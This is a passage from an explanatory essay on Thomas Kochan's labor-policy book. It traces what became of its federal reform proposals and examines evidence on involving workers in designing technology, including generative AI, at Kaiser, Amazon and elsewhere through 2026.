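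### What became of the policy proposals

By late 2026 Congress had enacted none of the three federal reforms most central to the contract: a higher minimum wage, national paid family leave and a new labor law. The federal minimum wage was still $7.25 an hour, unchanged since 2009. In March 2021 the Senate voted 58 to 42 against adding a $15 minimum to the pandemic relief bill. That same month the House passed the PRO Act, which would have made it easier to form unions, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2021 the House approved four weeks of paid leave as part of a large spending bill. The Senate dropped the leave, and the resulting climate and health law of 2022 did not include it.

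Kochan's first priority, public investment with labor standards attached, did better for a while. Congress passed an infrastructure law in 2021, and the 2022 climate law gave larger tax credits to clean energy projects that paid prevailing wages and hired apprentices. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of those credits. Biden also ordered federal contractors to pay at least $15 an hour, close to what the 2016 book had asked for, but Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025. Training was the easiest thing to agree on, as it had been in the course's negotiation exercise. The 2025 law that cut the energy credits also opened federal Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, to short job-training programs from July 2026.

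States did more, and by 2026 most had minimum wages above the federal level and more than a dozen had passed paid family leave laws. Kochan also turned to the states. MIT Sloan's *Thomas Kochan* lists an October 2024 op-ed in which he urged a yes vote on letting rideshare drivers unionize. Massachusetts voters approved the measure that November. It allows drivers to bargain with companies such as Uber and Lyft under state supervision without becoming employees, much like the arrangement he had described to Roche four years earlier.

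## Who decides how AI is used at work: the book's argument about technology from 2017 to 2026

Technology took up only a few pages of the 2016 book, but Kochan gave it more weight with each revision. By 2021 he and Lee Dyer wanted unions to help bring in technology that enhances human work, which assumes that people can influence how technology develops. Kochan gave his main reason for believing this in a 2017 interview with MIT Sloan. He said that a company that designs a system before asking whether its workers have the skills to use it invests too much in technology and doesn't get the full benefit. Companies that involve users in the design find more applications, train people better and perform better.

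### Designing technology and work together

The reasoning is that workers know how the job is actually done. A clerk or a nurse knows which cases don't fit the standard procedure and which steps people skip because they don't work. An engineer who never hears this designs for the job as the manual describes it, and the company discovers the mismatch only after paying for the system. Changing a mock-up costs much less than changing an installed system. Workers who helped plan a system also know how to use it when it arrives. But they may hold back what they know if they expect to lose their jobs to the system, so involvement works best with some promise of job security.

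Companies often reverse this order because of how they divide responsibilities. Kochan and Cutcher Gershenfeld (2000), in *Integrating Social and Technical Systems*, observed that engineers usually handled the machines and human resources departments handled the people. Arora, Dyer and Kochan (2020), in *A Case Study of Integrating Technology and Work Systems*, call this the sequential model, in which a vendor or an IT department develops a tool and then brings it into the organization. (This is Barbara Dyer of MIT, not Lee Dyer.) In the integrated model, users help define the problem, and the company then adjusts the technology and the jobs together over several rounds.

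### What the studies of car plants and clinics found

The idea owes much to the car industry. General Motors spent billions of dollars on automation in the 1980s, including $650 million at one factory, and still did not match Japanese plants, as Litwin (2010) recounts in *Technological Change at Work*. In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) compared 62 assembly plants around the world to find out why. They scored each plant on how much of the work machines did and on whether it used mass or lean production. Lean plants kept small stocks of parts, trained people for several jobs and had workers solve problems and revise procedures. Workers there often installed and debugged new machines themselves, so the plant kept knowledge that would otherwise have left with the vendor.

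| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automation | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

The most automated lean plants clearly performed best, but the averages only modestly support the idea that machines achieve more in lean plants. More automated plants took 11 fewer hours per car under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production, and had about 25 fewer defects under both. MacDuffie and Krafcik stress that automation and productivity were more closely correlated in lean plants, but a correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how many hours automation saves. They also compared plants at one point in time, had very few lean plants with little automation, and measured a package of practices of which worker involvement was only one part.

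Litwin's own 2011 study in the *ILR Review* better isolates the effect of staff involvement. It examines a program for booking appointments at Kaiser Permanente clinics around Portland, Oregon. Kaiser switched the program on everywhere at the end of July 2005, so no clinic could delay until it was ready. But clinics differed in how much they involved their staff. Some relied heavily on "super-users", frontline employees who learned the program first, trained their colleagues and passed complaints up to the planners.

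Litwin followed 16 clinics for 35 months, using about 43,000 patient survey responses and a survey of 396 staff. In the 2010 working-paper version, patients' satisfaction with the time they spent on the phone rose by 0.42 standard deviations once the program was running. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation a clinic scored above average on involvement. Involvement had no measurable effect by itself.

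This is the best evidence for Kochan's claim about performance, but it has gaps. Litwin surveyed the staff only once, after the 35 months, and those in clinics where the program had gone well may have been more likely to remember being consulted. The same union agreement also protected jobs and wages at all the clinics, so the study can't show whether involvement works without such protection.

Arora and colleagues studied a more ambitious Kaiser project, a group of new clinics in Southern California called Health Hubs. Kaiser had spent more than $5 billion on electronic records between 2002 and 2008, mostly on the sequential model. It involved patients, doctors, staff and union representatives in the Health Hubs from the start and tested layouts in a warehouse mock-up. A joint committee of managers, frontline workers and union representatives planned new jobs, such as a nursing role that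 combined drawing blood, taking X-rays and checking patients in. Visits that had involved up to seven stops now took four.

The unions worried that the combined role would threaten lab technicians and insisted on bargaining over it in the usual way. Kaiser created the better-paid job but at first offered no training for it. One clinic rejected team-based nursing after several trials, and the check-in kiosks in some clinics were mostly unused.

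Arora and colleagues based the case on 73 interviews at ten clinics, along with earlier interviews and site visits. They call it a first step toward a rigorous evaluation, and it contains no measured results for health, cost or employment. A Kaiser labor-management trust paid for the research, Kaiser's managers proposed the clinics, and local leaders chose whom to interview. The case is useful for understanding how codesign works in practice, but it is weak evidence that codesign works better than the alternative.

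### The 2023 paper on generative AI

*Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* (Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) applies the book's argument to systems such as ChatGPT, citing the 2021 edition for its view that people can steer technology. The paper draws on more than 50 interviews, including 22 with AI experts, more than 20 with business leaders and eight with labor leaders. Although the paper is about worker voice, ordinary workers are not among the groups it lists.

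They want workers involved in defining the problem, designing the technology and the work around it, training, and arranging fair transitions for people whose jobs change or disappear. They think generative AI suits this approach because employees can try it on their own tasks without waiting for a specialist. Some companies already collected ideas through forums and internal competitions. In MIT Sloan's *Organizations need to integrate worker voices to maximize generative AI’s benefits* (2024), Armstrong cautioned that workers may suggest narrow uses, while managers look for bigger ones that are hard to see from the front line.

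In an imaginary call center, managers want shorter calls, but employees explain that they lose most of their time looking up company policy. So the center buys a tool that suggests answers. Employees then test it with the vendor and negotiate who can see the data it collects. That negotiation matters because workers in a contact center study that Kochan and colleagues cite approved of AI that helped them serve customers but objected to AI that monitored them.

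Training has to cover where the tool goes wrong. In a 2023 experiment at a large consulting firm, generative AI improved performance by 40 percent on a product development task and reduced it by 23 percent on a business problem. Newer models fail on different tasks, so employees need to keep checking for errors.

The transition is the hardest stage. Another study found that AI prompts raised call center workers' productivity by about 14 percent, mostly by helping the less experienced. At that rate, 88 people can handle the same number of calls as 100 did before. Even with good design, the center would have to decide whether to take on more business, retrain the other twelve, wait for people to leave or lay people off. It would also have to decide whether to pay the experienced employees whose conversations trained the tool, a question that Kochan and colleagues raise but don't answer.

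For that reason, their main conclusion about jobs goes further than their evidence. They write that the more kinds of people help define the problem, the more likely AI is to augment workers rather than displace them. This is plausible, but the studies they rely on mostly measure performance, and a tool that works better can also make it easier to cut staff.

### Bargaining over the decision and over its effects

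The interviews also show why companies rarely work this way. One person at a large AI developer said of codesign that "there's just no time", because the company was in a hurry to launch its products. An investor said that the vast majority of the AI development they saw was "labor-replacing as opposed to labor-augmenting". Another expert described a colleague who could not get hospitals to adopt a breast cancer detection tool. The colleague thought the tool could replace all the radiologists, and the radiologists weren't interested.

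Most workers have less power to refuse than radiologists do. Unions represented only about 10 percent of American workers in 2023, and 6 percent of those in the private sector. Even a strong union may have no contract with the companies building AI. A labor leader in entertainment told Kochan and colleagues that the union had a contract with the eight biggest employers in Hollywood, but none with OpenAI or Microsoft.

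US law makes early involvement harder still. An employer must negotiate over a mandatory subject of bargaining, such as wages, if the union asks. Kochan and colleagues write that the decision to introduce a new technology is not a mandatory subject, so an employer can decline to discuss it. But a unionized employer generally has to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as layoffs and retraining.

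Kaiser and its unions called their 2005 agreement on electronic records the "Effects Bargain". According to Litwin, Kaiser extended job and wage security to cover changes caused by the new technology and paid for union coordinators on the project teams. In return, the unions committed to making the system succeed. They gained real influence over how Kaiser introduced the system, but Kaiser had already chosen it. The law thus gives workers the most leverage over retraining and transitions and the least while a company is deciding what to build or buy, which is when Kochan thinks their knowledge is most useful.

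Many European countries do this differently. In Germany and Scandinavia, employees elect works councils, which most employers must consult before introducing technology that affects the workforce. American unions can win something similar if they are strong enough. After strikes in 2023, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot use AI in place of a credited and paid writer. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but the writer still gets the credit and normal pay. Actors won the right to approve digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for them.

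### Whether competition leaves companies a choice

Competition may leave employers less choice than Kochan's argument assumes. If a rival replaces most of its call center with AI and cuts its prices, a company that retrains and keeps twelve surplus employees will have higher costs and may lose customers, whatever its managers believe.

Part of the reply is that companies that ignore their workers can lose money too. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, points to Ford, which rehired veteran engineers after failures in AI systems. A Ford executive admitted that the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. But the risk of such losses doesn't protect workers where replacing them works well, so something else has to stop competitors from gaining by it.

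The Hollywood agreements did this by covering the main studios together, so none of them could undercut the others by dropping its writers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* goes further, attributing slow wage growth to policies that shifted power to employers and concluding that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. Stronger bargaining power is a better answer to competition than voluntary codesign, but a studio that has to pay writers still competes with companies that never signed the contract.

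### Amazon since 2017

In 2017, Kochan used Amazon as his example of people and robots working well together. Software placed popular goods where workers could reach them quickly, and people handled the packaging and routing. He acknowledged that some retail jobs had disappeared, but said that new warehouse jobs had replaced them and that some of these paid more.

For several years, events supported him. Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, to almost 1.2 million, while the company installed robots on a huge scale. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the US workforce, which would avoid more than 600,000 hires. A warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, already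 needed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have without the new automation, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. The company said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

These are mostly plans, and they concern future hiring more than layoffs. That makes them hard to bargain over, because a union negotiates for people who already have jobs. Amazon was also already a weak example of worker voice. Kochan said that people who understood warehouses and logistics had designed the system, but he didn't say that warehouse workers had any part in it. When workers at a Staten Island warehouse voted for a union in 2022, Amazon contested the result and refused to bargain. The robots made people more productive as long as the remaining tasks still needed people. Amazon decided to keep working on automating those tasks, and its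 workers had no say in the decision.

### From tasks to jobs

In 2023 Kochan and colleagues wrote that generative AI could generally automate only some of the tasks within a job, not the whole job. One company they studied used it for a single task that its customer service teams took turns doing because they disliked it. By late 2026 their description is out of date, at least for software. AI agents can carry out long series of steps on their own and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

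Jobs can also disappear when AI takes over only part of each one, as they might in the call center. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford research using payroll data, in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 16 percent in the fields most exposed to AI. When the Stanford economists first published their findings in 2025, employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses came mainly where people used AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. Higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain some of the drop.

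The pattern fits Kochan's view that the way employers use AI matters. It fits less well with the hope that AI would help beginners most, as it had in the call center study. A tool that helps beginners perform like veterans makes them more productive, but an employer may then need fewer of them. An experienced worker with an AI agent may not need a junior colleague. This is bad news for the young people to whom Kochan first addressed the book. Employers will also eventually run short of experienced workers if they stop hiring inexperienced ones.

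### Unions, Microsoft and Kochan's recent work

The course for worker representatives that Kochan planned in 2021 went ahead. MIT Open Learning had reported that he would create it with an activist group and the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. By December 2023, the institute had worked for several years with one of the paper's authors on an online MITx course about giving workers a voice in decisions on technology.

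That same month Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a partnership. Microsoft promised to keep unions informed about developments in AI, unions would pass on workers' experience to its developers, and both would work together on policy and skills. Somers reports in *The secret to successful AI implementations?* that Kochan called it a "positive development". The partnership addressed the complaint from Hollywood that unions had no dealings with the companies that make AI, but these terms gave unions no power to block or change a product.

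Training has been one visible result of such cooperation. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a party to the partnership, announced an academy to teach 400,000 teachers about AI over five years, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A more binding agreement came from ordinary bargaining at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns. In another case of effects bargaining, Microsoft agreed to notify the union when AI might affect its members' work and to bargain over the impact on request. Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, and the partnership gave unions no say in the decision.

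Kochan's own position has changed little. In *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity* (2026), he welcomed Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which is about AI, for its call to respect workers' right to a voice in shaping the future of work. He again urged companies to work with employees to augment their skills instead of destroying jobs. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) returned to the book's voice gap and linked it to problems such as high anxiety and feeling physically unsafe at work. The link could run both ways, since managers who run a workplace badly may both leave it dangerous and ignore what workers say.

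Kaiser remains the closest example of a working model. A 2026 MIT report described an agreement between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions to include workers' input in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*. Such an agreement can cover decisions that US law otherwise leaves to management. It was made at one of the most heavily unionized employers in American health care, where tens of thousands of the Alliance's members had struck for five days in October 2025, mainly over pay and staffing.
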